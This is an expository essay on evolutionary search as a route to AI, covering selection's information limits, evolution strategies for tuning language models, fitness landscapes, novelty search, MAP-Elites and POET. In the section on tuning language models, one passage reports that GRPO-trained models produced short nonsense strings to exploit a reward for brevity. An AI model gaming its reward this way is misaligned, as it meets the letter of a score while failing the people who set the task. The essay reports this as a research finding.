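Newell's doubt was too strong as a general claim. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any earlier program, and its only outside information about good play was the results of its own games. But it needed about 44 million games, and it learned from more than their results. It searched ahead at every move, and gradient descent adjusted its network to match what the search had found. Each game therefore gave it a correction for every move, which is close to what Newell recommended.

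### How much selection can pass on

One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a search keeps the better half of its candidates, each keep-or-discard verdict gives at most one bit. Stricter selection gives less per candidate, about 0.08 bits on average when only the top 1% survive, because nearly all the verdicts are "discard". Ranking 1,000 candidates from best to worst gives about 8.5 bits per candidate, which is still very little if each candidate has a million parameters.

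Real searches get much less information from each evaluation than the maximum. Hillis's seeding left 224 bits open in each list of exchanges. At one useful bit per evaluation, 224 evaluations would have filled in a list, but his longest runs used about 330 million. Each score applies to the whole network and usually doesn't show which exchange caused a failure.

The physicist David MacKay worked out how quickly a population can accumulate such information, in a 1999 paper that became a chapter of his textbook on information theory. In his model, each candidate is a string of G bits. Each bit has a good value and a bad one, and the score is the number of good bits. In each generation, the parents produce twice as many children as the population can hold, and the half with the higher scores survive. Without recombination, a child is a copy of one parent with a few bits flipped, while with recombination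 it takes each bit at random from one of two parents.

MacKay found that a population with genomes of G bits gains about one good bit per generation without recombination, and on the order of the square root of G with it. The square root comes from the spread of scores. If each bit is good or bad independently, the scores vary like the number of heads in G coin tosses, with a standard deviation of about half the square root of G. Keeping the better half of a bell curve raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations. Recombination then reshuffles the bits, which restores most of the spread for the next round. Mutation can't do this, because once most bits are good, most flips lower the score. A mutation rate high enough to spread the scores widely would lower the average by more than selection could raise it.

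For a string of a million bits, half of them good at the start, a population with recombination gains about 300 good bits per generation early on, and nearly all the bits are good after about 2,500 generations. Without recombination, this takes on the order of a million generations.

A gain of 300 bits doesn't break the limit of one bit per candidate, because scoring a population of several thousand can provide up to several thousand bits. Without recombination, most of this information is wasted, because when two candidates each find a different improvement, their descendants compete until one of the improvements dies out. Recombination lets a later candidate inherit both. The population must be well above the square root of G, though, or chance will eliminate many good bits before they spread.

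MacKay's model also assumes that scoring is free of noise, that the worse half always loses, that parents pair at random, and that each bit adds to the score independently of the others. The last assumption matters most, and it fails for most things people want to evolve. An exchange in a sorting network, or an instruction in one of Friedberg's programs, may help or harm depending on the rest of the network or program. Recombination then breaks up good combinations as well as making them. Otto and Lenormand (2002), discussing why animals and plants have sex, note that the conditions favouring high rates of recombination are often quite restrictive.

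Other estimates are lower. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates a 1995 result that natural selection typically adds a small fraction of a bit per generation to any part of an organism, even with sexual reproduction. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a 2007 essay by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued for a limit of about one bit per generation for a whole gene pool, but Yudkowsky's own simulation didn't match this argument. When Wei Dai, a reader, rewrote the simulation, the amount of information a population could maintain grew as the inverse square of the mutation rate, which agrees with MacKay. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* accepts the square-root rate for random mating and perfect selection, and suggests that Worden may have made assumptions that rule this case out. MacKay's figure is therefore best read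 as what recombination can achieve when the parts of a candidate don't interact.

### Why natural selection is slower still

In another essay, Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, used two formulas from population genetics to show how slowly a single improvement spreads:

```
generations to spread through the population = 2 ln(N) / s
probability that it spreads at all           = 2s
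```

N is the size of the population, and s is the advantage, so s = 0.03 means that carriers have 3% more children than others. Such a mutation takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, and it has only a 6% chance of spreading at all, because it starts in a single carrier, who may die childless. In a population of a million, with one copying error per hundred million bases, the same mutation recurs about once in a hundred generations. Since each recurrence has a 6% chance of spreading, the average wait for one that does is about 1,700 generations.

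Both formulas are standard approximations that assume a well-mixed population of constant size. The first also assumes that each individual has one copy of the gene. With two copies, as in animals, the result rises from 768 to about 814. The second goes back to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane in 1927, and his full equation gives 5.8% for this case.

Yudkowsky's conclusion about complex adaptations needs qualifying. If mutation B helps only when mutation A is present, selection favors B only slightly until A is common, so an adaptation made of dependent parts may take a thousand generations for each part. But a sexual population can spread many independent improvements at the same time, as in MacKay's model.

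Little of this slowness carries over to a computer, which can fill the whole population with copies of the best candidate in one generation and keep it from being lost by accident. But mutation still doesn't use any information about why a candidate failed. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a human programmer, who can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

### Learning from the losers

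A search that only keeps or discards candidates throws away most of what their scores reveal. Evolution strategies, a branch of evolutionary search that began in Germany in the 1960s, now usually work differently. The search has one current set of parameters. It makes many copies, adds random noise to each, scores them all, and moves the parameters towards the noise that scored well and away from the noise that scored badly:

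```
g     = (1 / (N × σ)) × sum over i of  F(θ + σ × ε_i) × ε_i
new θ = θ + α × g
```

Here θ is the list of current parameters and N is the number of copies. For copy number i, ε_i is a list of random numbers, one for each parameter, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The noise size σ sets how far the copies stray from θ, F is the fitness function, and α sets the length of the step. g estimates the slope of the score, which is how much the score would rise with each parameter. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, point out that this estimate works even when the score jumps instead of changing smoothly, because averaging over the noise smooths it.

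Suppose a candidate has two parameters, x and y, and its score is 3x + y, a formula the search has no access to. The current parameters are (1, 1), σ is 0.1, and the noise values are round to keep the arithmetic easy. Subtracting the average score of 4.0 makes the weights easier to read.

| Noise | Candidate | Score | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (1.1, 0.9) | 4.2 | +0.2 |
| (−1, 1) | (0.9, 1.1) | 3.8 | −0.2 |
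| (1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1) | 4.4 | +0.4 |
| (−1, −1) | (0.9, 0.9) | 3.6 | −0.4 |

Multiplying each noise pair by its weight and adding the results gives (1.2, 0.4). Dividing by N × σ = 0.4 gives (3, 1), which is the true slope. With only the first two candidates, the same calculation gives (2, −2), which has the wrong sign for y because the search can't separate the effects of x and y. A small step in that direction would still raise the score, since x affects it more than y does.

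The confusion gets worse as parameters are added, because every score reflects all the random changes at once. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, derive the size of the error when the score is locally a straight slope. They consider directions of noise tested in pairs, once added and once subtracted. With d parameters and N directions, the average squared error, divided by the squared length of the true slope, is

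```
(d + 1) / N
```

With a billion parameters, the search needs to try a billion directions, which takes two billion evaluations, just to bring the typical error down to the size of the slope. Bringing it down to a tenth of the slope takes a hundred times as many. Gradient descent gets the exact slope for all billion parameters, on the same test data, by running the network once forwards and once backwards, which takes about as much computation as three evaluations. Minsky had listed as a great virtue of hill-climbing that its effort grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. That is much better than exponential growth, but the effort is still very large with a billion parameters.

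### Tuning language models with thirty candidates

For years people evolved only networks with a few million parameters at most. In 2017 Such and colleagues evolved networks of up to about four million parameters with a genetic algorithm that used only mutation. The same year, Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used evolution strategies to train networks to play Atari games and control simulated bodies. Their results were comparable to those of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, usually by gradient descent. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, report that the method needed more trials than reinforcement learning. They put its population at 10,000, whereas Sarkar and colleagues give a maximum of 1,440.

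Qiu and colleagues then applied evolution strategies to all the parameters of seven language models, with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters each. Their population was 30. The models had already been trained by gradient descent, and the aim was to make them better at Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. The score depended on the final answer alone. For comparison, they tuned the same models with PPO and GRPO, two standard forms of reinforcement learning, using the same number of training examples. Four of the seven models gave these percentages of correct answers:

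| Model | Before tuning | PPO | GRPO (better of two settings) | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolution strategies beat the rival methods on all seven, although Qiu and colleagues tuned the rivals' settings for each model and used the same settings across models for their own method. In a separate test that rewarded short answers, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless the researchers added a penalty for drifting from the original model. Evolution strategies didn't do this. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the method favours regions where most nearby models also score well, and that few models near one exploiting a narrow loophole would do so.

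Countdown is only one narrow task, and later comparisons were closer. Sarkar and colleagues developed EGGROLL, a version that builds each block of noise from two thin strips of random numbers so that a graphics chip can test many candidates at once. On Countdown, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, EGGROLL reached 35% against 23% for GRPO in the same time on the same hardware. This was partly because EGGROLL used less memory, so it could generate 1,024 answers in parallel and GRPO only 64. On Qwen models the two methods performed about equally. EGGROLL also raised a 14-billion-parameter model from 13% to 30% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, but GRPO needed too much memory to be run for comparison.

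Kaya and Hashemi improved EGGROLL by comparing each candidate with the average of the others instead of testing every direction twice. In the same running time, the 14-billion-parameter model they tuned reached 79% on a set of school math problems, up from 71%. They tested their method only against EGGROLL, so the result doesn't show how it compares with gradient-based training.

### Why thirty can be enough

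By the formula above, 30 candidates should be far too few for 7 billion parameters. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the resulting estimate of the useful direction is very inaccurate. For every unit the parameters move in that direction, they move about 15,000 units in irrelevant ones. Yet the model kept improving, even though all 30 candidates copied from it scored worse than it did for much of the training.

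On a perfectly straight slope, moving sideways costs nothing, however far the parameters go. It does harm only when the score curves downwards on either side. Dailey and colleagues' estimate of the progress from one step has roughly this form:

```
gain = progress along the slope  −  α² × C / (2N)
```

C is the downward curvature of the score, added up over all directions. A larger population shrinks only the second term, so once that term is small, more candidates add almost nothing. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model learning small Sudoku puzzles, the gain levelled off at about 30 candidates. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, which depends instead on how many directions the score is sensitive to, and how sharply.

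The same account explains how a population can show which way to improve the model even when every candidate makes it worse. In a space with billions of dimensions, all the random changes have almost exactly the same length, so curvature lowers their scores by about the same amount. The remaining differences between the scores still indicate which directions are better. When Dailey and colleagues followed only the best of the 30 candidates, scaled down to a normal step, the model improved more slowly than when they averaged all 30, so the lower scores had been useful too.

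Kaya and Hashemi's results fit this explanation. Their method halves the error of the estimate for the same number of evaluations, but in 13 of 14 settings the lower error made no detectable difference to the final result. The improvement came from using the saved time to run more steps.

A trained language model seems sensitive to few directions because tuning mostly adjusts abilities it already has. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, restricted tuning to a small random slice of the parameter space. With 200 adjustable numbers, a model with hundreds of millions of parameters reached 90% of the performance of full tuning on one language task. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, cite a more extreme result, where a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks by changing just 13 parameters.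 At 16 bits each, those parameters take up 208 bits, which a search could plausibly gather at a bit or less per evaluation. All 7 billion parameters of a whole model would take up 112 billion bits at the same precision.

Even a population of 30 may be more than some tasks need. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) improved models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with a population of 2. To do this, they had to skip the common step of rescaling scores to a standard spread, because with two candidates it turns any difference, however small, into +1 and −1. They don't claim that 2 is always enough. If both candidates answer the same number of questions correctly, that round gives the search no information, and this happens more often with small batches of questions.

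*Hyper-ES* (2026) is more sceptical about tuning all the parameters directly. It argues that the random drift can make training unstable even when progress is small, and it restricts the search to a small space built from directions already known to improve the model. This makes a small population more informative, but it requires finding those directions first.

### Starting from nothing

These successes don't show that evolution strategies could have trained the language models from scratch. A network with random parameters has no abilities to adjust, so the search would have to produce everything that gradient descent put into a trained model.

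Sarkar and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They trained a six-layer network to predict text one character at a time, starting from random parameters and using populations from 2 to 1,048,576. The smallest population did much worse than the larger ones, and they concluded that large populations are critical for this kind of training. The best result was 3.40 bits per character, where lower is better. A comparable network trained by gradient descent on batches of the same size reached 3.58.

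This comparison favors evolution less than it seems to, because the largest population used about 180 times as many hours of computing as the gradient-based run and the baseline was weak. The baseline was a transformer, the usual design for language models, trained with the plainest form of gradient descent, which works poorly for transformers. Neither result is good in absolute terms, since an ordinary file-compression program usually needs fewer than 3 bits per character for English text. The experiment shows that extra computation can partly make up for poor information when data are scarce, but that this takes a lot of computation even for a tiny model.

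Starting from random parameters doesn't always require a huge population. Dailey and colleagues trained a network with 60,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits using only 16 candidates per step. But digit recognition is one of the easiest tasks in machine learning, and the network is more than 100,000 times smaller than the language models they tuned. Nobody seems to have trained a capable language model from random parameters this way, and the experiments so far suggest that the number of evaluations needed grows quickly with how much the model has to learn.

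### What no amount of scoring can teach efficiently

For some tasks, the problem is more basic than the amount of computation required. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant's theory of evolvability, published in full in 2009, concerns what a population can learn in a feasible time from performance alone. Each situation an organism meets is described by n yes-or-no facts, and the organism gives a yes-or-no response. Every situation has an ideal response, and an organism's performance is how often it gives the ideal response across the situations it meets. In each generation, the population can try only a feasible number of mutants, each in a feasible number of situations, and it moves to one that performs better or at least no worse. A number is feasible if it grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A type of behaviour is evolvable if some scheme of mutation reliably gets close to the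 ideal within a feasible number of generations.

In 2008 Vitaly Feldman proved that evolvability in this sense is equivalent to a type of learning in which the learner never sees an individual example. It can only propose a response rule and find out, to limited accuracy, how well that rule agrees with the ideal one. Many useful kinds of rule can be learned this way when the mix of situations is known, so they are also evolvable. But Feldman's proof builds the learning method into the scheme of mutation, so it doesn't show that random changes would be enough.

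Parity is the standard example of something that can't evolve. There are 100 switches, and the ideal response is "yes" when an odd number of the switches in a secret subset are on. If the subset is switches 1 and 2, a candidate that checks for an odd number among switches 1, 2 and 3 is wrong exactly when switch 3 is on, which is half the time if the settings are random. A candidate that checks only switch 57 is also wrong half the time. Every wrong subset scores exactly 50%, however close it is to the right one, and there are about 10^30 subsets to try.

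Using a more sophisticated kind of candidate doesn't help. For any response rule, at most 100 of those 10^30 parities can agree with it more than 55% or less than 45% of the time, so testing a rule eliminates almost none of the parities.

Yet parity is easy for a learner that sees individual examples. Each setting of the switches, with its correct answer, gives one linear equation about which switches belong to the subset. Slightly more than 100 examples are usually enough, and a computer solves the equations almost instantly. The same examples would be useless to an evolutionary search that received only the percentage of correct answers, because averaging destroys the information in the individual answers.

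Gradient descent also struggles with large parities when it averages over many examples, so this doesn't count in its favour. Nobody has shown that intelligence depends on evolving anything like a parity directly, so this also doesn't show that evolving intelligence is infeasible. A search could instead try to evolve a program that learns parities from examples during its lifetime. For that to work, programs with only part of a method for solving equations would have to score higher than programs with none, and it isn't obvious that they would.

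## Where the climb stalls, and searching for difference instead

Whether a half-finished solution scores better than none depends on the shape of the fitness landscape, and three shapes cause most of the trouble.

### Peaks, plateaus and false trails

Suppose a search is evolving a four-legged robot and can change either its legs or the rhythm in which they move. The scores are the metres it covers in ten seconds:

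| | Crawling rhythm | Walking rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| Short legs | 3 | 1 |
| Long legs | 1 | 9 |

The short-legged crawler is on a local peak. A better robot is two changes away, but either change alone makes the crawler trip, so selection usually removes the altered robot before it gets the second change. The search may therefore never find the better robot.

On a plateau, neighbouring candidates all have the same score. Suppose a combination scores 1 if it opens a lock and 0 if it doesn't. Turning one wheel almost never changes the score, so the search can only try combinations at random until it finds the right one. The parity problem also has a plateau, because every wrong subset of switches scores 50%.

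A deceptive score gives plenty of guidance, but in the wrong direction. For example, we might score a fly in a room by how close it gets to some flowers just outside a closed window, when the way out is an open door in the opposite wall. Flying towards the window raises the score and flying towards the door lowers it, so the fly ends up against the glass. A large mutation can sometimes escape a small peak, but here the score keeps falling all the way from the window to the door.

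People often supposed that false peaks were the main obstacle to learning by hill-climbing. Minsky agreed that they could be troublesome, but thought that in very difficult problems it was usually harder to find any significant peak at all. He called this the "Mesa Phenomenon", after flat-topped hills with steep sides, because a small change to a parameter usually makes either no difference or a very large one. A search that takes small steps therefore wanders without learning anything, and taking steps long enough to leave the flat ground is no longer really hill-climbing.

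### Friedberg's machine

Minsky's example was Richard Friedberg's program-writing machine, which took about a thousand times longer than chance. Minsky blamed plateaus as well as poor credit assignment. The machine changed one instruction at a time, and its only feedback was whether the whole program had worked. Changing one instruction in a broken program nearly always gives another broken program, so most steps gave no useful feedback.

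In *A Learning Machine* (1959), Friedberg, Dunham and North tried to improve the method by changing how the machine generated programs and how it credited instructions, and by giving it a few useful instructions to start from. The machine then did only slightly worse than chance. They compared it with machines that had no scoring mechanism and concluded that grading individual instructions could help a machine learn.

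Minsky disagreed. He thought each improvement might have helped only by making the search more random, which would bring its performance closer to that of random guessing. He wanted to see at least one result better than chance before crediting the learning mechanism. In his view, the real success came when the researchers broke a problem into parts and solved them in order, which didn't use the learning mechanism.

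Breaking up a problem helps because small probabilities multiply. Suppose one random program in 300,000 performs a certain small task, and the same is true of a second, unrelated task. Only about one in 90 billion performs both. A search that can find a program for the first task, keep it, and then look for the second needs only about 600,000 attempts, but this requires a selection rule that preserves programs that perform only the first task.

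### Who supplies the stepping stones

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested how much this matters. They used digital organisms, the self-copying programs Ofria had so much trouble with, in a simulated world called Avida.

The researchers wanted to see whether the organisms would evolve a function called EQU, which compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The only logical operation among the 26 available instructions was NAND, which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU needs at least five NANDs, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it by hand had 19 instructions.

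Each population began with 3,600 identical programs that could copy themselves but not perform any logic. Performing one of nine logic functions multiplied a program's processing time by a factor ranging from 2 for the easiest functions to 32 for EQU. These factors multiplied together, so a program that performed one function with a factor of 2 and another with a factor of 4 ran eight times as fast.

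Under these rules, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. The researchers then ran 50 more populations in which only EQU earned a reward. None of them evolved it, even though they tried more programs on average (21.5 million compared with 12.2 million). This doesn't prove that EQU can't evolve this way, since the true rate could be as high as about 6%, but even that is far below the first group's 46%.

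Because the computer can record every birth, Lenski and colleagues could trace the complete ancestry of a program that performed EQU. In the population they studied most closely, 111 programs in that line of descent differed from their parents. The changes improved fitness in 45 cases, had no effect on it in 48 and reduced it in 18. The change just before EQU destroyed the program's ability to perform the NAND function and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had that defect, but the next mutation in one of their descendants produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. So a population can sometimes cross a fitness valley by luck, if the valley is only a step or two wide.

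The new function also reused old parts. The first program in that population to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions.

Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to complain that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding the simpler functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, and that their results showed why. This is a good answer in biology, where a crude eye is useful without anyone having planned it, but in a search for artificial intelligence, someone has to arrange for the intermediate stages to be rewarded. In Avida, Lenski's team knew that EQU could be built from simpler logic, so they rewarded all the simpler functions and scaled the rewards to difficulty.

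However, they did not need to know which simpler functions would lead to EQU. They tested 360 more populations under 36 other sets of rules, each of which left out the reward for one or two of the simpler functions. EQU still evolved in 124 of these populations, including at least one under each set. A designer therefore doesn't need to find the correct sequence of stepping stones if she can reward a wide variety of them. That is easy for two-input logic, where one can list every function, but nobody has a similar list for general intelligence.

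### Slopes too long to climb

Artem Kaznatcheev proved in a 2019 paper in *Genetics* that a search can also fail on a landscape with no false peaks, plateaus or misleading slopes. He argued that interactions between genes can make the landscape more like a maze than a mountain, according to the University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution*.

*Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) explains one of Kaznatcheev's constructions, which uses strings of bits. The population always moves to the best string one bit away. The landscape has a single peak, and a short uphill path leads to it from every point. He showed that if the population takes k steps to reach the peak on one such landscape, adding two bits can produce another on which it takes 2(k + 1) steps.

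Starting from 2 steps for 2 bits, this gives 6 steps for 4 bits, 14 for 6 and 30 for 8. For 100 bits it gives about 2 million billion steps, which would take 71 million years at one step per second. The population improves with every step, but it takes a very long route because the best available mutation is rarely the one that leads to the short path.

Another rule for choosing mutations might avoid this detour, but Kaznatcheev also proved that on some landscapes, finding any local peak is as hard as the hardest problems in a class called PLS. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve all such problems in a feasible time. If they are right, neither evolution nor any other method can reliably reach a peak on these landscapes, as *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) points out.

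These results are about the worst case, and some landscapes are provably easy to climb. Suppose we draw a line between every two bits that affect each other's value. If the lines never form a loop, every uphill path on a landscape of n bits has at most n(n + 1)/2 steps, or 5,050 steps for 100 bits, according to *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (2024). *Vertex cover number of valued constraints is a structural parameter* (2026) proves that climbing is also fast when every interaction includes at least one bit from a small group. It is unclear which kind of landscape people would face if they tried to evolve intelligence.

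An engineer may not need a peak anyway. A population that climbs forever is still improving, and Kaznatcheev sees hard landscapes as a reason natural evolution can continue without end. His result matters most to people who assume that selection has had time to find the best design. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) is more worrying for an engineer, because it concerns the time needed to find sequences with a particular new function. On many landscapes, that time grows exponentially with sequence length, even when a broad slope leads towards the target.

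### Rewarding whatever is new

If a score misleads the search, one can stop using it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, replaced the fitness function with a measure of how different a candidate's behaviour is from anything the search has seen before:

```
novelty(x) = (1 / k) × sum over i = 1 to k of  distance(x, neighbour i)
```

The neighbours are the k candidates whose behaviour is most like that of x. They come from the current population and an archive of earlier candidates that were very novel when they appeared. Without the archive, the search could reward a return to behaviours it had abandoned. The search still checks whether each candidate has reached the goal, but only to determine when to stop.

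Suppose the candidates are robots in a maze. A robot's behaviour is the place where it stops, and the distance between two behaviours is the square of the straight-line distance between those places. With k = 2, a robot that stops 1 and 2 metres from its nearest neighbours has a novelty of (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5. A robot that stops in an empty corridor, 10 and 12 metres from its nearest neighbours, has a novelty of (100 + 144) / 2 = 122. The second robot will have many more descendants, whether or not the corridor leads anywhere.

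Lehman and Stanley argue that searching for new behaviours is better than trying every candidate, because there are far fewer behaviours than candidates. Countless different programs make a robot stop in the same corner, for example. A two-legged robot can fall over in a limited number of ways, and once the search has found them, the robot must stay upright for a while to do anything new.

They tested this on two mazes. A small neural network steered each robot, using sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the goal. The ordinary fitness function rewarded robots for stopping close to the goal in a straight line, and both mazes had dead ends that led close to it. As a further comparison, the researchers gave every robot a random score. Each method had 40 runs of up to 250,000 evaluations, with these numbers of successes:

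| | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard maze | 39 | 3 | 4 |

In the medium maze, the search for novelty took about 18,000 evaluations on average, compared with about 56,000 for the ordinary score. In the hard maze, the ordinary score was no more useful than random numbers. Lehman and Stanley also evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot. The robot walked 4.0 metres on average with controllers evolved for novelty, and 2.9 metres with controllers evolved to walk far.

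The hard maze shows that a reasonable-looking score can be useless, but Lehman and Stanley designed it to be deceptive. A score based on the remaining distance along the corridors would have led the robots straight to the goal, but calculating it requires already knowing the way through the maze.

### Somebody chooses what counts as different

The search for novelty did not use the goal's location, but its designers knew that the task was to reach a place. They defined behaviour as the place where a robot stopped, and ignored its speed, its route and how often it turned. Lehman and Stanley say the measure has to distinguish the kinds of behaviour one hopes to find.

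They tried several other measures of behaviour. One was the robot's distance from the goal, so robots in opposite corners could count as identical, and only 11 of 40 runs solved the hard maze. Coarser measures of position did much better. When the maze was divided into a grid of 16 squares, the search still found solutions, although it took about three times as many evaluations.

They then recorded each robot's position at 200 moments instead of only at the end, so 400 numbers described each behaviour. The search did about as well as before, despite the many more possible routes. It mostly failed when they removed two of the outer walls, because robots could then wander into the empty space outside and stop somewhere new every time without learning anything about mazes. The search for novelty solved this version in 5 of 100 runs, which was not significantly better than the 2 of 100 for the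 search using the ordinary score.

So the method seems to depend more on whether there are easy ways to be different than on how many numbers describe a behaviour. Because of the maze walls, reaching anywhere new required learning to steer. A program that writes text has no such constraint and could produce a new string of nonsense every time. To prevent this, a designer would have to specify which differences matter, and for intelligent behaviour that is close to defining intelligence.

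### Keeping the best of every kind

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, acknowledge that novelty search works poorly when there are too many possible behaviours. Their method, MAP-Elites, brings back the fitness function but makes each candidate compete only with similar ones. To find fast robots of many shapes, it works like this:

1. The user chooses a score, such as speed, and a few features of interest, such as height and weight.
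2. The computer divides each feature into ranges. Each combination of ranges, such as "tall and light", is a cell in a grid.
3. It generates some random robots, measures them and puts each one in the cell it belongs to. If two belong in the same cell, it keeps the faster.
4. It picks an occupied cell at random, makes a varied copy of the robot there and measures the copy's speed, height and weight.
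5. It puts the copy in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot. Otherwise it discards the copy.
6. It repeats the last two steps until it runs out of time.

The robot with short legs and a crawling rhythm shows why this can help. Under ordinary selection, a long-legged crawler covers 1 metre, loses to short-legged crawlers that cover 3, and dies out. If leg length is one of the features, the long-legged crawler has its own cell and survives. One change of rhythm then produces the robot that covers 9 metres.

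But this works only because someone chose leg length to sort the robots by. If they had chosen colour instead, the long-legged crawler would have competed with a short-legged one of the same colour and lost. The user also can't include every feature that might matter, because the grid would grow too large. With ten ranges for each feature, two features give 100 cells and ten features give 10 billion.

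Mouret and Clune also cite a 2015 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, in which MAP-Elites found better candidates for each cell than separate searches aimed at one cell each. A good candidate for one cell often descended from candidates in quite different cells.

### Evolving the problems too

MAP-Elites and novelty search both work on a fixed problem. Hillis's test cases evolved, but the task was always sorting. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, argue that no amount of competition at a fixed task, such as playing Go, will produce an intelligence that can also write poetry and invent mathematics. Their program, POET, therefore evolves the problems together with the systems that solve them.

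The problems are obstacle courses for a simulated robot with two legs. A course can have gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground, and a handful of numbers describe how difficult each is. POET starts with flat ground and one neural network to control the robot there, and repeats three operations:

- It makes mutated copies of courses that their robots can already cross. It keeps a copy only if the robot it starts with scores neither too low nor too high there, and it prefers courses unlike those it has seen. It holds up to 20 courses at once and removes the oldest to make room.
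- It improves the robot on each course with evolution strategies, using 512 noisy copies of the network at each step.
- It regularly tests robots on courses other than their own. If a visiting robot does better than the resident, the visitor takes over.

Some of the courses that POET created and solved were too hard to learn directly. Wang and colleagues took three of them, one with gaps, one with rough ground and one with stumps, and trained new robots on each from random parameters with the same evolution strategies. A robot needed 230 points to pass, but the best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The robots were stuck on a local peak, where they walked up to the obstacle and stood still until time ran out, because they lost 100 points if they fell.

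POET can get robots off such peaks by moving them between courses. In one example, a robot on flat ground learned to shuffle along in a crouch, and further training on that course didn't make it stand up. POET had copied the robot to a course with small stumps, where crouching made it stumble. After several hundred rounds, the copy learned to stand and jump. POET then moved the upright robot back to the flat ground, where it eventually scored 349. The crouching robot scored 309 with the same amount of computation. In three runs without such transfers, POET didn't solve any courses in the most difficult class.

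Wang and colleagues also compared POET with a more ordinary method, which trains a robot on a series of courses that get steadily more like the target. This often worked for easier targets but failed for harder ones. The comparison favours POET in two ways. First, every target was a course that POET had already solved, and POET isn't guaranteed to solve a course chosen in advance. Second, each robot in the comparison got only as much training as POET had used on the line of courses leading to that target. POET had also used computation on many other branches, and nobody knew beforehand which would be useful. Each POET run took about 10 days on 256 processor cores, for a robot with four joints.

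People still did much of the design. They chose the score for moving forward, the kinds of obstacle and the maximum size of each kind. POET could widen a gap, but it could not invent a river or a competitor. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, acknowledges that the original still had trouble balancing creativity against optimisation.

### Do ambitious goals mislead a search?

Stanley and Lehman drew a general conclusion from results like these, writing in 2011 that "to achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them." *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* explains that the more ambitious a goal is, the less information the score gives about how to reach it. Stanley told a workshop that the stepping stones to an invention almost never resemble the finished product, and gave an example from Picbreeder, a website where people breed images.

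The argument is that an ambitious design can be reached only through intermediate designs, that these don't look like the final one, and that selecting for closeness to the goal will therefore discard them. The first two claims seem right for most complicated things, but the third depends on how one scores closeness. Avida gave its largest reward for the goal, EQU, but also rewarded simpler functions that were useful on the way. Rewarding only EQU failed in all 50 populations.

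The success of language models is a problem for Stanley and Lehman's thesis, because gradient descent produced them by pursuing a single objective, predicting the next piece of text. Stanley and Lehman could answer that predicting text was never the ambitious goal. People wanted abilities such as proving theorems, but nobody scored an untrained network on those, and they came from training on a task that looked much more modest. On that reading, language models support the advice not to aim directly at a distant goal, but they give no reason to do without an objective.

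There is therefore good evidence for the narrow thesis that closeness to a distant goal is often a poor guide. The evidence for the broader thesis, that a search with no goal will achieve ambitious results, comes mostly from mazes and simple simulated bodies. Despite their slogan, Lehman and Stanley warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is "better" than searching for an objective, and they suggest using novelty to find a rough solution and a fitness function to refine it.

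Abandoning the goal also has a drawback. Someone who rewards novelty can't choose what she will get, so she must recognise something valuable when it appears. A person can do that at a glance with images, but recognising an early step towards intelligence would require knowing what such a step looks like.

### Artificial worlds that stop producing anything new

A search without a goal can reach intelligence only if it keeps producing new and more complex things. Researchers call this open-ended evolution and have tried to achieve it in simulated worlds since the early 1990s. These worlds usually have no score except survival and reproduction.

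In Tierra, a world Thomas Ray described in 1992, self-copying programs competed for a computer's resources. Some evolved into parasites that exploited other programs, and then immune hosts evolved. Two years later, PolyWorld gave its creatures simple bodies, and they began to flock and forage without being programmed to. But according to Lehman and Stanley, innovation in both worlds eventually slowed. A later world, Geb, passed a statistical test for open-ended evolution but still showed nothing like the diversity or complexity of nature.

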